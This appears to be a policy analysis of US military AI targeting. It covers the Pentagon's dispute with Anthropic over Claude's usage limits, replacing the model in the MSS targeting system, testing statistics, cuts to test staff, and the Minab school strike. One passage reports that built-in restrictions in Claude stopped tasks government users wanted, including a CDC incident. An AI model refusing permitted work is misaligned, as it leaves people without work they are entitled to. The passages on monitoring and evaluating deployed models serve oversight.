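The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them are responsible for how the country fights, while a company answers to its owners. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a supplier's permission. If the maker of every component set its own rules, a headquarters that runs dozens of programs might not know which ones it could use in an emergency.

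Anthropic argues that it knows best where its own model fails. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic thought Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

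The Pentagon is right that a supplier shouldn't decide individual operations, and Anthropic said it agreed. But "any lawful use" is a weak standard for a model that may not work. US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the military can lawfully put a model in one even if the model does the job badly. Anthropic's doubts about reliability were factual, so the Pentagon could have answered them with test results. A contract could have allowed Claude to be used in autonomous weapons once it passed an agreed test run by the Pentagon. The state would still have made the decision, but officials would have needed evidence that the model worked.

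The surveillance limit is harder to settle in this way, because it is about what the government may do to its citizens even with a perfectly reliable model. Congress has a better claim to decide that than either a company or the department that wants to use the model.

Supplier terms are also a fragile form of oversight, because the buyer can escape one company's limit by switching to a competitor that doesn't insist on it. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Anthropic is right, fewer suppliers will propose limits.

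### What a contract clause can enforce

Once Anthropic had handed over a model for a classified network, it had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. It couldn't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the feature couldn't block anything. The district court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit".

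The supplier would therefore learn of a breach only from a leak, a news report or another contractor. Asking how a model is used is also risky. An Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason for the designation, which gives other suppliers a good reason not to ask.

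Such a clause still has some force. Pentagon lawyers must consider it when they review a new project, an official who knows of a breach has grounds to report it, and the supplier can go to court if the breach becomes public. To give the clause more force, the contract would have to assign someone inside the classified system to check compliance. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general could examine the logs each year and tell the supplier whether users had kept to the terms, without describing any operation.

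Developers can control a model's use more directly by training it to refuse certain requests. The DC Circuit noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted done. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Built-in refusals can obstruct legitimate work, and they are a poor way to prevent autonomous attacks because a model usually can't tell where its output goes. A request to rank ten vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will read the answer or a program will pass it to a weapon.

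Neither of Anthropic's limits would have affected most of the targeting in MSS. As long as a person approves each strike, even without time to check it, a target list that Claude drafted presumably doesn't count as autonomous warfare. A contract that addressed the danger of unchecked approvals would cover how people use the software. For instance, it could require every generated statement to link to a dated source, and require the Pentagon to measure how often reviewers catch false statements.

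### Replacing the model

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on MSS had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October the BBC had learned that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The change took about seven months, one more than the president had allowed.

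Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. But he gave no error rates, and users can prefer a model even if it makes up more facts.

A new model needs fresh testing even if it is better on average. Suppose the old and new models each answer 980 of 1,000 test questions correctly. If they fail on entirely different questions, the new model makes 20 errors that the old one did not, and staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong will be watching for its errors instead of the new ones. Testers therefore need to compare the two models answer by answer as well as by total score.

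The prompts need testing too. Developers and users adjust their instructions until a particular model does what they want. One model may respond to "list confirmed launch sites" by leaving out doubtful ones, while another may include them without comment.

Small tools built by users are a bigger problem. A unit's Maven Logic function might depend on the old model writing "unknown" when a report has no date. If the new model guesses a date instead, the next program may treat an old report as current. The officer who built the function may have moved to another post, and perhaps nobody else knows it needs checking. To test such tools, the Pentagon would need a register of them, with a current owner and test cases for each. If a headquarters can choose among three models, it has three times as many combinations of tool and model to test.

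Users' habits also carry over from one model to the next. Analysts may have learned that cautious wording from Claude meant thin evidence, but another model might write with equal confidence about everything. They need time with recorded cases in which the new model fails. They may also be under pressure to use it regardless. One official told Vincent, "If you're going to bring me a product", then staff must first have run it through AI at least once. (The official was talking about GenAI.mil, which gained ChatGPT and Grok in August, and not about MSS.)

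Model updates raise the same problems on a smaller scale. The district court explained that Anthropic can't patch Claude like conventional software and must train a replacement model instead. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and that the Pentagon has added suppliers without adding enough people and facilities to evaluate them. A rule requiring new models to reach users within 30 days of release leaves little time for evaluation.

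Having more than one supplier does offer a safeguard, because MSS could put the same question to two models and alert the reviewer when the answers differ. This would expose many invented facts, since two models will seldom invent the same one. But it wouldn't help with bad source data. If the only record of the warehouse is ten years old and describes it as a missile store, both models are likely to repeat that description.

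## US testing rules since 2025: fewer testers and faster deployment

When the Pentagon replaced the language model in MSS, its independent testing office had about half as many civilian posts as in early 2025. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also told officials to deliver new AI models faster and given a new board the power to waive the department's own rules. Congress has ordered a standard way to assess military AI, but the assessments aren't due until January 2028. The importance of these changes depends on what proper testing of a targeting tool requires.

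### How to test a targeting tool

Testers first run the model alone on labelled data that engineers kept out of training, and count its errors separately for each sensor, terrain and kind of object. Separate counts need a lot of data. If 50 of 1,000 test images show snow and a detector is right on 45 of them, it scores 90% in snow, but with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Testers check a language model by asking it questions about a collection of reports, including some questions whose answers aren't in the reports.

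The next thing to test is the integrated system, which is the model together with the databases, maps and other programs around it. An accurate model can still contribute to a bad strike if an import drops the date from a record, or if one truck detected by two sensors appears as two trucks on the map. If a recommendation passes through five components and each handles 99% of cases correctly, about 5% of recommendations contain a fault. Testers can look for these faults by replaying recorded data for which they know the right answer at every step.

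Operational tests with planted false targets come next, ideally with a comparison group that does the same task with its old tools. These tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform. If one target in ten is false and reviewers know they are being tested, they will check more carefully than they would after weeks of recommendations that were nearly all correct. Planting fewer false targets makes the test more realistic, but collecting enough results then takes much longer.

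Monitoring continues after release because the weather, the enemy and the software change. For example, a separate team could pick a few approved targets at random each day and investigate them again, with more time and without seeing the first reviewer's reasoning. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. At that pace, a team that rechecked ten a day would cover about 3% and complete 300 checks in a month. The team should also look for missed targets in footage where the detector flagged nothing.

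Developers can test a model and its integration themselves, but tests with users need troops, a training range and an evaluator independent of the programme's managers. DOT&E is meant to fill that role for major weapons programmes.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose testers put 300 proposed targets through a targeting cell in realistic conditions, and the cell handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

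(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a cell makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. A cell that approves a wrong target 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a mistake. At that rate, about 130 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran would have been wrong. The true rate could be far lower, but testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. If the cell makes one mistake in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

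Trials are often less independent than they look. If testers make 300 trials by slightly varying 30 scenes, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the limit is then close to 10%.

The result also applies only to the conditions in the test. In its June 2026 memorandum on AI, the White House defines *reliability* as performing without failure "under given conditions", and *robustness* as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions. Three hundred good results in a desert are evidence of reliability there, but almost no evidence of how the system would perform in a city. Testers could divide the 300 trials equally among five theatres, but with 60 trials in each, the limit for any one theatre would be about 5%.

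Updating the model also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, but testers can measure by how much. They run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and count how often the recommendations differ. If 5% differ, and staff respond to identical recommendations as they did before, the new failure rate is at most five percentage points above the old one, so the limit rises from 1% to 6%. Counting the differences takes little work because nobody has to know which version is right. Analysts can then examine only the cases that changed, such as 500 out of 10,000. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make.

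### Cuts to the independent testing office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop every function the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel. He argued that the office did redundant work and slowed weapons deliveries. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reported that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former senior defence officials agreed weapons might reach troops sooner but warned of losing independent oversight.

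Sources give different figures for the office's earlier size. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts, some of which may have been empty.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
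| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some posts, mostly in space and cyber, but the land warfare team still has only about a quarter of its former posts. The office's budget has also shrunk. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a June 2025 news report that the Pentagon was cutting the budget by 80%, and the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut it by two thirds.

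DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes, with 173 on its list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. That works out at about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it and about four in January 2026. These ratios don't reflect the expertise the office lost. Staff told GAO that they had received extra programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted staff access to test data for about two months, and staff lost some of the secure rooms they use for classified programmes.

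For targeting software, the limits of DOT&E's legal duties may matter as much as the office's size. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes outside the "major" category, including classified ones and those on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. DOT&E staff feared that the military services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. A small office will presumably prioritise the programmes named in law, which may not include advisory software.

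The services still run their own operational tests after the cuts, but fewer outsiders check how they design those tests and report the results. The Pentagon has also cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, who might have noticed some of the same mistakes.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, often called the AI Acceleration Strategy, on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means roughly that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.)

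In his best-known instruction, Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the Pentagon can start using the newest models no more than 30 days after companies release them to the public. This requires the CDAO to make quick deployment possible, but it doesn't require any command to install a particular model. Kane and Chaudhry describe it more broadly, as a requirement to adopt leading models within 30 days. Hegseth also made quick deployment "a primary procurement criterion", which gives suppliers that deliver quickly an advantage in winning contracts. The other primary criterion is "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, and he set none for error rates on military tasks.

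The strategy's measures of success have a similar gap, because they don't explicitly include wrong targets. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how fast seven priority projects deploy AI, and for measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission impact. Officials could count wrong targets as part of mission impact, but Hegseth did not define the term. He also ordered a funding review for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which could discourage commands from practising without the software.

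Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting and approvals to run software on military networks. This could mean that officials should remove whatever delays testing, which would be welcome, or that testing is itself a blocker. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth used similar words in a speech, calling barriers in these areas "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

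The Barrier Removal Board decides how the sentence applies in practice. The undersecretary for research and engineering runs the board, which meets monthly "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The undersecretary's office also receives the monthly reports on speed and, under Feinberg's March memo, has to approve MSS for military networks. The same office can therefore press for a deadline, waive a rule that would delay it, and accept the security risk. Hegseth did not tell the board to publish its waivers.

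The priority projects include Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for planning and decision support, including "kill chain execution". Another project, Ender's Foundry, builds simulations that could in principle supply many of the trials that evaluators need. Hegseth wanted the first users to demonstrate each project within six months, or by about 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status, but they did not explain how they knew. The strategy called for progress reports only to two senior officials, so the public silence is weak evidence that no demonstration took place. Still, outsiders can't tell whether seven months of faster deployment had produced tools that work.

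### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Its four policy "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust and controllable, and must test it rigorously. Under adoption, they must give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Trump did not set out what officials should do when a model is available before testing is finished.

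In the memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods by 3 October. Agencies have to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never see them. Trump also asked for a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for neither naming an office responsible for assurance nor providing money for it. They are partly right about the office, because Trump didn't say who would apply the methods to each new model. They also criticise the memorandum for requiring new models within a month, which is a mistake because the 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's strategy.

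One provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially change an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is mainly a response to the dispute with Anthropic, but it could also help testers, because a supplier can't quietly replace the version they tested.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about its order to update Directive 3000.09. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing, or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

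### Which requirements officials can waive

Safeguards set by Pentagon policy are easier to remove than those set by law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, pointed out to Congress that the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's other internal rules even more easily, but it can't set aside an act of Congress.

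| Requirement | Basis | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Pentagon rules on testing and certifying software | Department policy | The Barrier Removal Board |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need; the department can rewrite it |
| Standard testing methods for national security AI | NSPM-11 | The president |
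| Operational testing of major weapons before full-rate production | Law | Congress |
| Assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Law (fiscal 2026 defence act) | Congress |

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver of the directive, and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form. An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. These duties apply to autonomous weapons, so section 1061 would not require anyone to tell Congress if the Barrier Removal Board waived a test of software that ranks targets for an officer.

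### What Congress has required and proposed

The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Section 1533, the most relevant to targeting tools, requires a team under the CDAO to write the standard assessment framework. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing and security, with more demanding assessments for riskier uses. The team was due to be set up by June 2026, and the framework is due in June 2027. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

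Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, fault the provision because it sets no minimum standard of performance and its timetable is slow compared with the rate at which companies release models. They accept that a threshold written into law could quickly go out of date. They also point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. MSS, with 100,000 users, easily qualifies. A specialised program that nominates targets for a single headquarters could make equally deadly mistakes, but it might have only 50 users and fall outside the definition.

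Three other sections relate to testing. Section 1534 sets up a task force on isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Section 1513 calls for security standards against threats such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a model learns from. Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officials to report by 31 January 2027 on policy for advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

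For fiscal 2027, both armed services committees drafted rules that deal more directly with the decision to strike. The House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The policy would also need procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The draft also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models, according to the committee's summary.

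The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they are much more common than disasters and can expose a fault before anyone dies. DOT&E would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. DOT&E is a sensible choice for this work, but without more staff it would be a large new duty for the office's 45 civilians.

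Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text and the House published its own version, with differences still to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on deputy directors for DOT&E, a repository for test data, and an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes. GAO had raised the first two subjects after Hegseth's cuts removed the senior deputy posts and the contract stoppage interrupted access to data.

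### Whether evaluation can keep up

There is a good case for faster deployment. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the current approach but call the removal of many old barriers "long overdue". The results of long tests also go out of date with the next release, and delay can lead to deaths. Suppose staff wrongly approve 2% of targets with the current model and would wrongly approve 1% with a new one. At 340 targets a day, every 30 days of delay would lead to about 100 more wrong approvals.

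If the new model instead raises the error rate from 2% to 3% and nobody notices for 30 days, the result is also about 100 additional wrong approvals. Monitoring might not reveal the change in time, because evaluators would need to recheck nearly 4,000 targets under each model to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. At ten targets a day, that would take more than a year. Frequent updates are therefore a reason to make testing before release faster and more regular, rather than to rely on finding problems afterwards.

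Kane and Chaudhry mainly object that the Pentagon added suppliers faster than it added evaluators. Thirty days can be enough to test one model if the people and data are ready. A targeting cell running 300 trials at 15 minutes each needs 75 hours, or about two working weeks. But if each of the eight cleared suppliers released three models a year, testing all 24 would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one cell. That estimate covers only one tool in one theatre and excludes the work of designing the trials and judging the answers.

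They also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators distrust and work around a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied. The operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven's early detectors fit this description. MSS is a counterexample, since its use spread rapidly without any published error rate. With a popular tool, the greater danger is probably that staff trust it too much.

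The Pentagon could keep most of the speed of its current deployments by running each new model alongside the old one for a few weeks. Staff would see only the old model's recommendations, while evaluators examined the cases where the two models disagreed. Troops would still get the new model within about a month of its release if the Pentagon had enough evaluators.

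## The Minab school strike: out-of-date target data in the 2026 Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that the missiles were American and the target data out of date. The building had once been part of the naval base next to it. US forces were using MSS in the campaign, and people have argued since about whether AI contributed to the mistake. The satellite images and the names of the dead are reliable, but nearly everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

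### The pace of the campaign

Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used MSS to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to Klare, senior officials said MSS identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's digital and AI chief later declared under oath that US forces had hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours using MSS, with help from xAI's model Grok. That declaration was for a lawsuit against xAI, and other accounts name Claude as the language model in MSS at the time.

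A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer than that to check each target, because analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war and reviewers can work in parallel. The number of reviewers is not public, but if 20 had been on duty around the clock for the last two days before the war, they would have had about 58 minutes per target. Over the whole campaign, the average slowed to one target about every four minutes, which suggests that US forces began with a long list prepared in advance.

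Nobody can calculate an error rate from one known mistake among 13,000 strikes. The Minab strike became known because so many children died and people filmed the rubble, but a missile strike that destroyed a warehouse the Iranian navy had abandoned years earlier would probably count as a success.

### From naval building to school

In satellite images from 2013, roads connect the school building to the rest of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By September 2016 a barrier separated the two, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that CNN also found a fence and a separate entrance in images from 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation summarised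 in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

The school was still easy to mistake for part of the base. It lay inside the same outer wall, according to the Associated Press (AP) reconstruction *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It was also one of more than 30 schools with the same name that Iran had set up for families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions, although many of its pupils were local children from the Baluch minority. An analyst who saw the name in a report might have linked the school to the Guard, but that link would not have made the building a lawful target.

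Anyone could have found the school with an internet search. Reuters found that it had a colourful website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti (2026) noted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, written for the news site Semafor, that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

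### An analyst's note and an old database

At least one American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times also ran. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so commanders never received the information, according to a summary in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An unnamed US official gave AP much the same account and added that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

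The two accounts differ on what the analyst recorded. According to The Decoder's summary, the analyst flagged changes at the site, while AP's official said the analyst had identified the building as a school. Any colleague who read that it was a school should have taken it off the target list, but if the note described only new walls and a new gate, they would still have had to work out what those changes meant. In both accounts, the note was stored where target developers didn't look.

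The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and is replacing it with the more automated Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO reported long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

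The MIDB record for the Minab building had two problems. It was out of date because nobody had updated it after the building changed, and it wasn't linked to the system that held an analyst's correction. Checking the age of every record would have found the first problem but not the analyst's note. Linking the two systems would have brought up the note, but it wouldn't help with the many buildings that no analyst has looked at again. MARS could help with both problems if it links the sources and someone is responsible for resolving conflicts between them.

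Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the blogger dolos, suggests how this could happen. The whole naval compound would have had a single reference number in the database, with separate aim points for individual buildings. Planners would have put these into a contingency plan for war with Iran, which staff then reviewed at routine conferences and in each new crisis. This is informed guesswork, not reporting, but it would explain how the reviews missed the error. A reviewer who asked whether the compound was still a naval base would correctly have answered yes, even though the aim point for one building was wrong.

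Old imagery can't fully explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence went up and a year after the playground markings were visible. An analyst who compared it with an image from 2013 could have seen the difference. The label "naval facility" was probably older than the imagery, and whoever looked at the imagery may have been checking whether the building still stood rather than what it was used for.

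### The warnings before the strike

Three sources told CNN that, just before the war, senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway, according to Reed. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war. Cohen writes in a follow-up CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that the warnings were in critical databases.

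The reports don't make clear how specific the warnings were. Commanders might have seen a warning attached to the Minab record, or a general message that much of the list was old. A general warning is easier to ignore because it doesn't show officers where to start. If 600 of 1,000 records carry the same alert, an officer with two days left can't re-vet them all. But the officer can start with the targets where a mistake would kill the most civilians, such as buildings in or beside a town, and postpone strikes on any targets that haven't been checked in time.

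Postponing a strike can make it less effective, because the enemy is least prepared on the first day of a war, and ships and commanders may leave a base within hours. That is a good reason to strike a pier or a headquarters early, but a weaker reason to strike a secondary building at the edge of a compound, because the building would still have been there a week later.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
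|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Roads connect the building to the naval base | Satellite images |
| By September 2016 | A barrier separates the building from the base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Playground markings are visible from above | Satellite image that Bloomberg described |
| 2019 | An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to MIDB | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Senior officials receive warnings that target data needs re-vetting | Three unnamed CNN sources |
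| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Video, photographs and victims' names |
| Within a week | Two damage reviews indicate US responsibility | Unnamed officials |
| April | An outside officer submits findings to Central Command | Unnamed officials and members of Congress |
| October | Hegseth's advisers reportedly tell staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections | Bloomberg report |

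### The strike and its victims

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40. AP found that staff started telephoning parents to collect their children when the news reached the school. Accounts conflict on when the missiles hit. Most of the accounts Airwars (2026) collected put the first impact between 11:15 and 11:30 local time, while Just Security puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Just Security and Iran's education ministry count three. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room.

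A teacher who survived said less than a minute passed between the two impacts, but the doctor's account implies a longer gap. In either case the second missile was probably already in flight, so only checks before launch, not an assessment of the damage from the first missile, could have saved the people in the prayer room.

The missiles were almost certainly American. A researcher at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, examined footage for Reuters and identified one missile as a type of Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, though he did not rule out a previously unknown weapon. Neither Israel nor Iran is known to have Tomahawks. The US military also marked a strike at Minab's location on a map it showed to journalists on 4 March.

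Airwars puts the number of dead at 157 to 168 and the number of injured at 95 to 111. Its researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. Iranian state media also reported 168 deaths, after lower early counts. In April a local prosecutor lowered the official count to 156, including 120 pupils. Many bodies were unrecognisable and some needed DNA tests, which may explain the revision.

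Some reports still give higher totals. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives 182, apparently by adding 14 adults to an early count of 168 children. Airwars' range is the best available, because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name instead of relying on the government's list. Boys had the ground floor of the building and girls the floor above, although many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

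### Vetting and the cuts to civilian-harm staff

According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether anyone started the vetting process, which the article describes as optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Semafor's sources said reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. These statements describe normal practice and do not establish what happened to the Minab record. If CNN's sources are right, at least some targets went forward without the fresh vetting that the warnings called for.

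Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Counterterrorism forces mostly tracked individuals, while a war plan with thousands of fixed targets needs many people who know how to keep records current.

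The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Hegseth's orders reduced them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. AP reports that the cuts also stopped work on updating the *no-strike lists* of schools, hospitals and other protected places. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction, had been doing that work.

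An up-to-date no-strike list could have stopped the strike even if the target record was wrong, because staff compare each target's coordinates with the list. But the school had existed for years before the cuts, and Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024, told AP that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The error therefore predated the cuts, but the cuts ended one of the few efforts that might have found it. Nobody knows whether the center's staff would have reached Minab by February 2026.

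It is equally uncertain whether Central Command's old team would have caught the mistake. Ten people working 12 hours a day for the last two days before the war would have had 240 hours, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, which is enough to search online maps. One person would have had 24 hours, or 86 seconds for each target. In practice, reviewers would concentrate on targets close to civilians and so have more time for each, but one person would still have only a tenth as much time as ten people.

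### How a reviewer can approve a false record

Suppose an officer opened the Minab record the day before the war and saw the label "naval facility", accurate coordinates, and an image of a building inside the wall of a real naval base. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers with outdated information and no older pictures for comparison had little reason to doubt the target. Even a careful, experienced officer could have approved it, and more time would not have helped much, because nothing on the screen contradicted the label.

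Adding reviewers would not have helped much either, because they would all have read the same entry, and an error the first couldn't see in it would also be hidden from the others. Three reviewers would all miss a false record less than 1% of the time if each had an 80% chance of catching it, but that calculation assumes their chances are independent.

Semafor's sources described another safeguard that could have failed for the same reason. When reviewers notice an anomaly, they can send the target for analysis by computer vision software, which compares images pixel by pixel to find changes. But the changes at Minab stood out mainly when someone compared images, so reviewers might have had no reason to request the analysis. Automatically comparing images of every fixed target would have removed the need for a reviewer to notice an anomaly first.

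Several checks could have caught the error, and each involves information from outside the target record:

- **Comparing old and new images.** The wall, the gate and the playground would have stood out beside a picture from 2013.
- **Searching the other intelligence databases.** This would have found the 2019 note.
- **Searching public sources.** The school's website and business listing would have named it.
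- **Checking a current no-strike list.** This would have worked only if someone had already added the school.

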